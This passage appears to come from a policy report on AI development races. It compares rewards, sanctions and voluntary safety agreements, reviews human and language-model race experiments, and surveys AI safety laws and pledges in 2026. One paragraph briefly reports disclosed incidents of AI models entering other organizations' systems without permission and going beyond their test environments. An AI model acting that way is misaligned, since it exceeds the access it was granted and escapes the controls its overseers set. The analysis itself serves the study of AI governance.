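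The agreement also improved on blanket sanctions. It prevented the over-regulation they cause when s_α is 0.3 and reduced the unsafe conduct that remains under them in the dilemma zone when s_α is 1.

Han and colleagues report that safe refusers prevail at higher risks. This is odd, because the payoffs in their preprint favor signatories, who drop their precautions against a safe refuser and usually beat it. Both kinds of developer are safe among their own kind, so which one prevails matters little for this result.

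In another version, an outside institution sanctions the cheats, so there are no enforcers for free-riders to replace. The results were similar when the institution reduced a cheat's speed by 1. A reduction of only 0.5 left more unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone, probably because a cheat with a speed advantage of 1.5 then slows only to the signatory's speed and keeps its early lead.

### Who estimates the risk instead

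The regulator doesn't need to know p_r under this scheme, but developers need some way of responding to it. In the model, they copy strategies with higher average payoffs, and those averages include the losses from disasters. This amounts to learning from a long record of earlier races.

Developers in the first race for a new technology have no such record. Two unsafe developers who have been lucky so far have earned 77 each, compared with 51 each for two signatories, whatever the true risk. Anyone who copies visible success will therefore refuse to sign until disasters are common enough to make unsafe development look less profitable. Real developers can also test their own systems and may know more about the danger than a regulator does, but they want the prize, which is a reason to distrust their optimism.

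Promises are also not the only way to avoid estimating p_r. In the race model, a flat fine on every unsafe developer would divide safe from unsafe races at the same point if it equaled half the prize, or 50 per round. To see this, count half a prize as 1 and ignore the small market terms:

| | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns after the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Rival is safe | 1 | 2s(1 − p_r) − 1 |
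| Rival is unsafe | 0 | s(1 − p_r) − 1 |

In both rows, safe development has the higher payoff exactly when s(1 − p_r) < 1, which again means p_r > 1 − 1/s. To impose the flat fine, the government would need to know the size of the prize and the length of a safe race, inspect everyone, and collect the fine even from developers who had just lost everything. With voluntary agreements, it needs to inspect only signatories. Still, the flat fine shows that over-regulation comes from sanctions of the wrong size, and that a government could in principle avoid it without asking developers for promises.

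### Signatories who race against refusers

The agreement works because signatories are willing to be unsafe when a rival refuses to sign. If enforcers kept their precautions in that case, they would earn 0.6 instead of 31 against an honest risk-taker, and the threshold for safety to spread would return to 0.78.

Han and colleagues also tried a version in which signatories remain safe without an agreement, and found similar results. But it doesn't test the most important assumption, because enforcers still turn unsafe when a rival refuses.

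People may well behave like these enforcers. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players tended to make the unsafe choice after a rival had made it. The experimenters conclude that governing a race may require weakening this reciprocity, whereas the voluntary agreement depends on it.

The threat also becomes more dangerous with more developers. Han and colleagues leave agreements among more than two developers for later work. If one refusal among five were enough to cancel an agreement, a single determined risk-taker could make all five unsafe. Agreements between pairs would avoid this only if a developer could be safe towards one rival and unsafe towards another, which is hard to imagine when all five are competing with the same product.

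### Breaches that nobody notices

In the model, the sanction begins one round after the breach, but a later start can make it useless. In a race of 100 steps with a speed advantage of 1.5, an institution that takes 1 off a cheat's speed must act before round 50, when the cheat has covered 75 steps. Otherwise, the cheat will still win. An enforcer who gives up 0.3 of its own speed must act before about round 36.

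Some cheats may escape detection. Suppose a cheat that is caught earns nothing, and one that escapes wins the prize unless a disaster strikes. At the lowest disaster probability in the dilemma zone, inspectors must catch more than half of all cheats to make cheating unprofitable among signatories. At a disaster probability of 0.6, catching about 17% is enough, because the risk of disaster provides most of the deterrence.

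Detection also matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the threat of a race takes the place of a contract. If that threat is credible, it can sustain restraint exactly when both firms do at least as well under permanent restraint as under permanent racing. This condition is close to the one for signing, but it assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately.

The threat works only if firms discover a breach quickly. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever technology is ahead of safety research, and the other values are the ones Fudenberg and Koh usually use (α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3 and safety research at half the firms' top speed). Under their formula, restraint survives only if firms discover a breach within about 0.61 units of time, a little over half the average time before a disaster would strike a racing firm. They suggest that outside evaluators who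 track a firm's internal work could shorten the delay.

### When the refuser harms somebody else

Developers who refuse to sign face no penalty, so they can still take worthwhile risks. This freedom is good only if the refuser alone bears the loss from a disaster. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) defends something close to this assumption, contrasting AI developers' more individual risks with those of climate change and nuclear war. If the assumption is right, and developers who sign but break their promise cause no trouble, the voluntary agreement separates the zones perfectly and outperforms every incentive in the earlier comparisons.

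With an external loss of 10 and s = 1.5, safety is better overall above a disaster probability of 4.3%, but developers still refuse to sign until it reaches about 33%. The expected loss is then 0.48, compared with 0.011 for forced safety. For any speed advantage, forced safety becomes the better policy once

E > s.

The voluntary agreement is no longer the better choice when a disaster's harm to outsiders exceeds the responsible developer's half of the prize. This threshold is low for a technology that could hurt many people.

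The government could charge developers for refusing to sign the agreement. At a disaster probability of 4.3%, a developer who refuses earns about 74 and one who signs earns 51, so the charge would have to be about 23 per round. The government would need to know the speed advantage and the harm a disaster would cause to set the charge, though still not how likely a disaster is. But developers would then have little real choice about signing.

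Some industries already penalize refusal much more heavily. Han and colleagues point out that a vaccine maker can collect the prize only after convincing the authorities that its product is safe. A developer who refuses all precautions in such a race therefore cannot sell its product.

Paying developers to sign is another possibility. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, studied a prisoner's dilemma in which players could first agree to cooperate. With enough money for either incentive, rewarding players who kept the agreement produced more cooperation than punishing those who broke it, because players who never signed escaped punishment. With an incentive of 2 per player, those who kept the agreement could outcompete those who refused to sign at a shared signing cost of up to 6 under rewards, but only up to 2 under punishment. Spending part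 of the budget on paying players to sign often helped both policies, and helped punishment more.

Everyone should sign in that game, so letting players refuse without penalty is a weakness. In the technology race, it is useful at low risk if outsiders are safe, but a weakness if they are unsafe. Payments for signing would therefore have to be small in the first case and large in the second.

### Rewards first, sanctions later

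A government could also change incentives over time. *First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) studies this in a public-goods game, where an institution has a fixed budget to encourage people to pay into a common pot. The institution first shares the budget among contributors as rewards, then spends it on fining those who don't contribute once contributors are common enough.

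In their main example, people play in groups of five. A contribution of 1 doubles in the pot and returns 0.4 to the contributor, so each person gains 0.6 by contributing nothing. If the institution has 2 to spend on rewards per group, a lone contributor would receive all of it, but five contributors would get only 0.4 each, which is less than the 0.6 they would gain by not contributing. Fines are instead largest when few people free-ride, since a lone free-rider would lose 2 while five would lose only 0.4 each.

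The same budget achieves more as rewards when contributors are rare and as fines when free-riders are rare. If both incentives are equally effective per unit spent, it is best to switch from rewards to fines when half the population contributes, or earlier if fines are more effective. By Chen and colleagues' formula, an institution that switches needs about 0.31 per person to turn a population of free-riders into one of contributors, compared with 0.6 if it uses only rewards or only fines. When a single free-rider appeared in a population of 10,000 contributors, restoring full cooperation cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much with rewards as with fines.

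Both arguments recommend starting with rewards, but for unrelated reasons. Chen and colleagues' switch to sanctions depends on how many people cooperate, whereas the 2021 advice depends on what people know about the risk. A policy can push people in the wrong direction in a technology race, but not in the public-goods game, where everyone should contribute.

Suppose a government spends a fixed sum per developer in the race model, first on rewards for safe developers and then, once half are safe, on fines for unsafe ones. At a disaster probability of 0.6, just over 10 per round is enough to reach the switch to fines, which then make everyone safe. At 0.1, it takes nearly 39. A budget of 20 would therefore work well at both levels of risk, leaving about three quarters of developers unsafe at the lower one. A budget of 40 would make everyone safe at both, so starting with rewards doesn't prevent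 over-regulation if the budget is large enough.

A more serious obstacle is that the race ends. In Chen and colleagues' model, people play repeatedly, so early free-riding does no lasting damage. In the race, an unsafe developer finishes after 67 rounds and usually beats any safe rival while the government is still paying rewards. The sequence could work over a series of races, such as successive generations of a product, but it offers little help if the prize that matters is the one for the first race.

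Combining rewards with punishments isn't always better than using rewards alone. *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons* (2021) examined groups that face a shared risk, as countries do with climate change, and found that rewards alone promoted cooperation better than the combination. But the combined policy used both at the same time, so the result doesn't rule out switching from one to the other.

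### Sanctions that wait for evidence

A government could follow the 2021 advice more closely by starting sanctions when the measured risk crosses a threshold. The measurement could be fairly rough. With no external loss and s = 1.5, the ideal threshold is a third, and setting it 10 percentage points too high or too low gives an expected loss of 0.0075, compared with 0.083 for forcing everyone to be safe. An external loss would lower the ideal threshold and make errors more harmful.

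A sanction that reduces an unsafe developer's speed by 1 has to begin before round 50 in this case too, so even strong evidence that arrives in round 60 comes too late. An announced threshold may lead developers to hurry before the sanction starts, or to avoid tests that could trigger it.

Developers often learn about a danger before the regulator does. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) looked for the policy with the best guaranteed result when a regulator doesn't know what a developer might learn. The policy they found leaves additional research untaxed up to a fixed limit, then stops it. Without a tax, the developer stays as responsive as possible to news about harms and benefits. The limit protects the public from a developer who keeps finding weak reasons for optimism and would otherwise continue indefinitely. Under other policies, the losses in that case could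 be arbitrarily large.

This resembles a sanction that starts late, but it limits the amount of research, and careful developers have to stop at the limit too. If the regulator can also learn about the technology, Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. A regulator that can't learn about it has to set the limit before anyone knows how dangerous the technology is.

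## Experiments on rewards, sanctions and racing

Whether these policies would work depends on how people respond to incentives and rivals. The models mostly rely on assumptions about these responses, some of which experiments can test. Most experiments on rewards and sanctions use cooperation games such as the public-goods game, and researchers have only recently run experiments in which people race each other.

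### Rewards and sanctions in cooperation games

Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007), in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, compared rewards and sanctions among 144 students in groups of four. In each round, every student divided six tokens between a private account, which paid that student 10 cents per token, and a group account, which paid each of the four members 5 cents per token. A token in the group account therefore earned the group 20 cents in total, but the student who contributed it received 5 cents instead of 10.

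For the first ten rounds nobody could reward or sanction anyone, and average contributions fell from 53% of tokens to 44%. In the next ten rounds, students in some groups received six extra tokens per round, which they could keep or spend on each other. Each token spent cost the student 10 cents and either added 10 cents to another member's earnings or took 10 cents away. Nine groups could only reward, nine could only sanction, nine could do both and nine could do neither.

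Rewards raised contributions at first, but contributions dropped sharply from the seventeenth round and ended below those of the groups with no incentives. Sanctions kept contributions above 50%. Groups that could use both rewards and sanctions contributed and earned the most. Over the ten rounds, they contributed significantly more than groups with neither. The evidence that rewards alone raised average contributions was weaker, and sanctions alone did not significantly change the average.

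Rewards faded because students stopped giving them:

| Groups could | Extra tokens spent on rewards, first to last round | Extra tokens spent on sanctions, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 41% to 3% | – |
| Sanction | – | 31% to 16% |
| Do both | 42% to 8% | 8% to 10% |

The rewards students gave seem to have raised contributions. In the groups that could only reward, a student who received one token contributed about one token more in the next round. In the groups that could only sanction, losing one token raised the next contribution by about a tenth of a token. Rewards still became rare, much as rewarders do in the race model. The rules probably made this worse, because students couldn't identify each other from one round to the next and so couldn't favor those who had rewarded them.

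Each sanction destroyed 20 cents in total, and Sefton and colleagues found that groups with only sanctions earned less than the other groups, although the gap narrowed as students used fewer sanctions. Some students also sanctioned others who had contributed far more than average. This cannot happen in the race model, where sanctioners slow only unsafe rivals.

Rewards did better in a longer game run by David Rand and colleagues, described in *Carrots trump sticks for fostering cooperation* (Yong, 2009). Both incentives increased cooperation over many rounds, but groups that could reward earned far more than groups that could sanction. Sefton's rewards only moved money from one student to another, so they could raise a group's earnings only by raising contributions. A reward worth more to the recipient than the giver gives up, like the effective rewards in the race model, also raises total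 earnings directly.

Sanctions worked better than rewards in an experiment where people met only once. In *The Carrot or the Stick*, Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2002) had one person propose how to split $2.40 with another. Depending on the condition, the second person could pay to increase the proposer's payoff, pay to reduce it, do either or do neither. Rewards alone had little effect on how generous the proposals were, sanctions alone had some, and offering both had a large effect. This agrees with Sefton's result that the two incentives work best together.

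### What the experiments find on average

*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combines 187 results from 76 papers. Each effect is the difference in average cooperation with and without the incentive, divided by the standard deviation. The average effect was 0.70 for sanctions and 0.51 for rewards. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person facing sanctions cooperates more than about 76% of people with no incentive, and the average person offered rewards cooperates more than about 69% of them.

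The difference between the two incentives was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and it nearly disappeared in games with repeated rounds:

| Type of game | Effect of sanctions | Effect of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| One round | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Repeated rounds | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Incentives free to give | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Incentives costly to give | 0.78 | 0.97 |

There is much less evidence on rewards than on sanctions, with 33 results compared with 154, and the effect of rewards in one-round games could be zero. Averages over many rounds can also hide a collapse in contributions. The estimated effect of rewards in Sefton's study is 0.87, well above the average for rewards, even though contributions in those groups had fallen below the no-incentive level by the last round.

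Balliet and colleagues suggest that costly incentives work better because people who pay for them seem to care about the group. Once the analysis allowed for cost, it made no difference whether the incentives came from other players or from outside, so this explanation does not seem to count against leaving incentives to a government.

The size of a sanction relative to its cost made no detectable difference either. The effect was 0.87 when one unit of money removed one unit from the target and 0.90 when it removed four. This comparison is weak because most of the studies used a ratio of one to three and only a handful used any other. In the race model, by contrast, the relative size of the two slowdowns can determine who wins. The experiment's location mattered more than the ratio. Sanctions had an average effect of 1.27 in Australia and practically none in Russia.

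These experiments support the assumptions that people respond to both rewards and sanctions and that some will pay to give them. They can't test the argument for using rewards when the risk is unknown, because more cooperation is always better in these games. The games also have no finish line, so one bad round does no lasting damage.

A race has many rounds, but most of the payoff comes once, at the end. It may therefore be more like the one-round games, where rewards and sanctions both had small effects, than the repeated ones. This is only an analogy, and the best way to test it is to have people play a race.

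### People in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online to play a short version of Han and colleagues' race. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, who played in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose in every round between a safe move, which advanced the company by 1 step, and an unsafe move, which advanced it by 1.5 steps. Each round also paid between 0.6 and 2.4 units, the same range as in the model with its usual values. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

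The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so players never knew which round would be the last. Each player could see the other's previous moves, earnings, progress and risk.

A winner who had been unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything earned in the race, depending on the group. As in the model, a winner who had been unsafe less often faced a proportionally smaller risk. The loser faced no risk and kept its earnings from the rounds, whereas in the original model an unsafe developer can suffer a disaster whether it wins or loses.

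Moving faster helped a player win, but it didn't make the race any shorter. Two players who were always safe would therefore expect 59 units each, and two who were always unsafe would expect 68 units multiplied by their chance of avoiding a setback. By this measure, safety is better for the pair when the maximum risk is above 13%. Applying the earlier test for risk dominance to these payoffs gives a threshold of about 66%, so the experiment happens to include one level of risk from each zone:

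| Maximum risk | Zone | Payoff to each of two safe players | Payoff to each of two unsafe players | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Innovation | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | Dilemma | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | Compliance | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Players' behavior hardly followed the zones. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They had also expected attitudes to risk to affect how safely people played. Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. This choice did not predict how often they were unsafe.

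The higher rate of unsafe choices at 10% is hard to interpret. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results. About 69% of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23% of those in the 60% group. In a simple comparison, players made significantly more unsafe choices at 10% than at either higher risk. The difference is no longer significant after adjusting for players' nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, and for partners' influence on each other.

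### What players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their rival had made one. The odds of an unsafe choice were then 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on what else the analysis included. A player who would otherwise be unsafe half the time would be unsafe about 65% to 70% of the time.

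In the preregistered analysis, which allows each pair to have its own general level of unsafe play, the odds are only 1.3 times as high, just short of statistical significance. Part of the pattern may therefore come from pairs settling into a shared habit rather than from each player reacting to the other's latest move.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each additional step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 27% in one full version of the analysis and 34% in the other, and only the second result was significant. When either player had just been unsafe, the estimated effect was close to zero or negative. Falling behind may lead a careful player to take risks, but there is little evidence that it makes an unsafe player take more.

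The experiment also tests the imitation model. When players strongly favor copying successful strategies, the version Fernández Domingos and Han fitted to this game predicts unsafe play about 99% of the time at the lowest risk, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. They could come close to people's actual behavior only by setting β to 0.01, where payoffs influence copying only weakly, and adding frequent random changes of strategy.

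Sanctions that slow both developers equally worked best at this same value of β in the 2021 simulations. The match is weak evidence, because each person in the experiment played one race, saw only one rival, and could not copy successful strangers. The experiment can't show how closely firms follow each other's profits over several years.

### What this suggests about incentives

The players received no rewards or sanctions for safety, so any lesson about incentives is an inference. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% cuts an always-unsafe player's expected payoff against an always-safe rival from about 49 units to 12, but it did not visibly change how people played. A fine that a developer pays only after winning would also make winning less valuable, so it might have less effect than its size suggests.

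Fines could work better if they came sooner. The setback was uncertain and came only at the end, whereas people in the cooperation games usually learned about a sanction right after the behavior that caused it. Players may also have found the risk hard to calculate, even though it was on their screens. The result is a reason to doubt that small changes in a distant, uncertain penalty work, but it provides little evidence about how well a certain fine in every round would work.

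Incentives that change developers' speed also change who is ahead. Rewarding a safe developer with extra speed creates the same gap as slowing an unsafe one by an equal amount, so the evidence on falling behind doesn't favor either approach. Both would help a safe developer keep up, and the experiment gives some reason to think that a developer who keeps up is less tempted to drop its precautions.

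Both would also leave the unsafe developer further behind. Players who had already been unsafe didn't become more reckless when they fell further behind. Jensen and colleagues' concern that a lagging developer will cut safety seems to apply more to a developer that still takes some precautions.

If developers do tend to match a rival's unsafe moves, preventing one developer's first unsafe move would also remove a reason for the other to act unsafely. A reward or sanction in place when the race begins could then achieve more than the same one introduced halfway through.

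### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* put seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the same two-player game and compared them with the people in the earlier experiment. Each model played against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, they chose the unsafe option this often:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
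| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The models responded differently to risk, which the averages don't show. GPT-5-nano was mostly safe whatever the risk. Gemini 3 Flash was unsafe in every round at a maximum risk of 10%, but only 54% of the time at 90%. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. It thus chose the constant strategy (always safe or always unsafe) that earns a pair of players more at each of these two risks, which people did not manage to do.

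People also varied much more. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of play, they found eleven common patterns, and about 13% of the sequences fitted none of them. People appeared in every pattern, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. A rival's previous move best predicted what a person or Claude Sonnet 5 would do next. It barely helped predict GPT-5-nano's next move, for which the gap between the players was the best predictor.

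The models were very sensitive to instructions. Telling a model that its company's executive was highly tolerant of risk, rather than highly averse to it, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models given both instructions. By contrast, people's measured attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to their play. An incentive that worked on language models might therefore fail on people, or work only with particular instructions.

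It is also unclear how well the seven models in the comparison understood the race. The researchers tested understanding on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but did not report the same test for those seven. The smaller model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time.

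The two OpenAI models did not become steadily less safe as rivals were added. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe between 84% and 87% of the time. The race model predicts that extra rivals make safety harder to sustain, but these results are a poor test of that prediction because there were only ten races for each model at each combination of risk and group size.

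### Testing rewards against sanctions

Neither race study compared rewards with sanctions, and no published experiment seems to have done so in a race of this kind. Fernández Domingos and Han leave interventions such as monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns to future work. The claim that rewards are safer when the risk is unknown therefore still depends on models.

Researchers could adapt the existing game by making safe players faster in one condition and unsafe players slower in another. With a maximum risk of 10%, the game would be a weak test of over-regulation. Two unsafe players can expect 61 units each and two safe players 59, so a sanction that made everyone safe would reduce their expected payoff by less than 4%. Suppressing unsafe play at low risk could do much harm only if the game made finishing early valuable, perhaps by letting fast pairs start another race.

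The players also knew the maximum risk exactly. To test the argument for rewards, an experiment would have to hide that number from whoever chooses the incentive and compare each choice's results at low and high risk.

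## Rewards and penalties in actual safety policy

To encourage safety among AI developers, governments have mostly chosen fines for breaking disclosure rules, and they offer little reward for being careful. These laws are too new for anyone to have measured whether they make AI safer, so most of the evidence on how rewards and penalties affect safety comes from older fields such as factory work, chemicals and aviation.

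### Fines for AI developers

The main measures that apply to developers of the most capable AI models, or soon will, are:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
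| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed on 29 September 2026 | None |

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not issue fines until August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Such an order is closer than a fine to the sanctions in the race model because it holds the developer back directly.

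SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. They must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's law is similar. The legislature first passed a version that allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated lower ones.

A developer can break California's SB 53 by hiding an incident, making a false statement about risk or ignoring its own safety framework. But it chooses much of what the framework promises, so it can lower its chance of a fine by promising less. Publishing the framework discourages this a little, because customers and employees can see how modest the promises are. In the voluntary agreement that Han and colleagues modeled, a developer can avoid sanctions by refusing to sign, whereas SB 53 requires it to have a framework.

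The fines are also tiny compared with the prize. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A $1 million fine is less than a millionth of that valuation. For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion, or about 0.1% of it.

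In the race model, a fine on unsafe developers causes over-regulation only if it is roughly half the prize or more. These fines are all much smaller, so they are unlikely to suppress much worthwhile risk-taking, but they would also hardly deter an unsafe developer who cared only about winning. Real companies also worry about customers, lawsuits and staff, so an official finding that a company broke the law may do more damage than the fine.

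The AI Act also includes a small reward for cooperation. When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider any commitments the company made under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Most of the leading Western developers signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, though it is still bound by the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### Proposals in Congress

No federal law had displaced these state rules by the start of December 2026, although several proposals would do so. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would have set state AI laws aside for three years, twice as long as the entire 18-month race in Gan's scenario.

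The draft, called the Great American AI Act, appeared shortly after Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier-model safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft led to a House bill called the FRONTIER Act. In statements published by Capitol Releases, the bill's supporters say it would require independent evaluation and incident reports from the largest developers, under uniform standards instead of "a fifty-state patchwork".

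Senators discussed a stronger draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while also overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A national framework from the White House (2026) was also only a proposal.

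The November midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that it is still unclear what form any federal effort on AI will take and that states may move faster. States were already passing more AI rules in the first half of the year, despite President Trump's warning not to (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

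H.R. 9925, a House bill, is the proposal that most resembles a sanction in the race model. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last about 45 days, and a final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed. A company that violated an order could face civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and people who willfully violated one could face up to ten years in prison.

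Suppose a safe developer needs 18 months to finish and an unsafe one needs 12. A provisional order followed by a final one would delay the unsafe developer by about four and a half months, but it would still finish first. If the Secretary renewed the final order once, the unsafe developer would need about 19 and a half months, and the safe one would win even if the government collected no fine.

However, it could issue such an order only after finding an imminent danger. This fits Han and colleagues' advice to save strong sanctions for risks known to be high, but the order might come too late to matter.

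Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about an antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. A common limit on speed worked best in Gan's model. But the exemption could also help established companies keep out new competitors, which is presumably what the administration meant by "moat-digging".

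### Pledges without penalties

The White House accord asks companies to check themselves. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team and then an outside auditor test whether the monitoring works, and have independent board members oversee the results.

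Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, so the threat of legislation gives them some reason to comply. They also had reputations to repair. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

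The chemical industry made a similar pledge after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Four years later the main US trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made its members adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and relations with local communities. The association set no explicit penalties for members who ignored the codes.

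King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the program using the emissions data that US plants must report by law. They compared each plant's toxic emissions with those of plants of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with worse records were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than nonmembers.

Members resembled the cheats in the voluntary-agreement model. But companies that join a program may differ from others in ways that also affect their emissions. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

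*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, found nearly the opposite for accidents, estimating that membership cut the likelihood of an accident at a plant by about 69%. The difference may arise because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbors. If so, a pledge without penalties can help companies avoid disasters that would hurt them, but does little to prevent harm to others.

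The AI accord improves on the early version of Responsible Care by including outside auditors. But nobody outside the companies can yet evaluate it the way King and Lenox evaluated the chemical program, because AI developers don't have to publish data that can be compared across companies as easily as plant emissions. Responsible Care also can't show whether companies would keep a pledge in a race for a single prize, since a chemical company that took precautions might lose some profit to a rival that didn't but would still be in business the next year.

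### Rewards for AI developers

Public money for AI safety goes mostly to researchers. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation and private donors offered $20 million for research on safe AI systems. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, with grants of up to £1 million. Such grants can produce safety methods that every developer may use, but they don't pay developers to use those methods, so they barely change the payoffs in the race unless the research makes precautions cheaper.

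Governments could also favor safe developers when they buy AI. The US government already sets other conditions on what it buys. Companies generally need a security authorization, under a program called FedRAMP, before they can sell cloud services to federal agencies. An executive order of July 2025 required agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and political neutrality. Requiring precautions against disaster in the same way would reward developers that take them, at little extra public expense, but only if those developers want government customers.

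Other proposals would reward developers with legal protection if they obtain certification or disclose information. California's SB 813, as first drafted in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state certify AI models. A developer sued for injury or property damage could then have used the certificate in its defense. US Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 offered developers immunity from some lawsuits over professional uses of their products if they published detailed information about their models.

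Protection from lawsuits is an odd reward for safety, because it is worth most to the developers most likely to cause harm. Suppose a disaster would lead to $1 billion in damages. The perfectly safe developer in the race model would save nothing. A certified developer with a 2% chance of causing a disaster would save $20 million on average, and one that fooled the certifier and has a 10% chance would save $100 million.

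Careful companies face groundless lawsuits too, so a shield would help them somewhat. But its overall effect depends on how well the certifier can tell safe developers from unsafe ones, which is hardest when the technology is new. The shield also moves the loss from a disaster onto the victims unless the government compensates them. A House draft would do the opposite and make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

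The largest public benefits for AI developers are often unrelated to safety. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) gives the example of Beijing, which committed 100 million yuan a year to subsidize computing power for companies that offer services based on large AI models. Shenzhen, Shanghai, Chengdu and other Chinese cities have similar programs. The paper describes them as a way to lower costs and improve products, and mentions no requirement to take precautions.

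These subsidies shouldn't count as rewards for safe developers, since unsafe companies receive the same help. Such help could even make a disaster more likely, as in Jensen and colleagues' model. But the amounts are modest. Beijing's 100 million yuan is about $14 million, while Qian and colleagues cite an estimate of over $100 million for training one model on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. The money would go further in adapting existing models to particular uses.

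Their own analysis covers one supplier of AI models and two competing companies that adapt its model. They find that computing subsidies benefit consumers only when computing and data preparation costs are already fairly low. This benefit doesn't show whether the products are safer, because the analysis measures what consumers gain from price and quality and doesn't include disasters.

### Inspections, publicity and grants at work

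Workplace safety offers better evidence, partly because California's inspectors chose some of their visits at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. Afterwards, the inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or made companies more likely to close.

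An inspector can fine an employer, order repairs and point out hazards the employer had missed. The study measures the combined effect of these actions, so the improvement can't be credited to penalties alone. Still, the study is good evidence that enforcement can prevent harm without an obvious loss of output.

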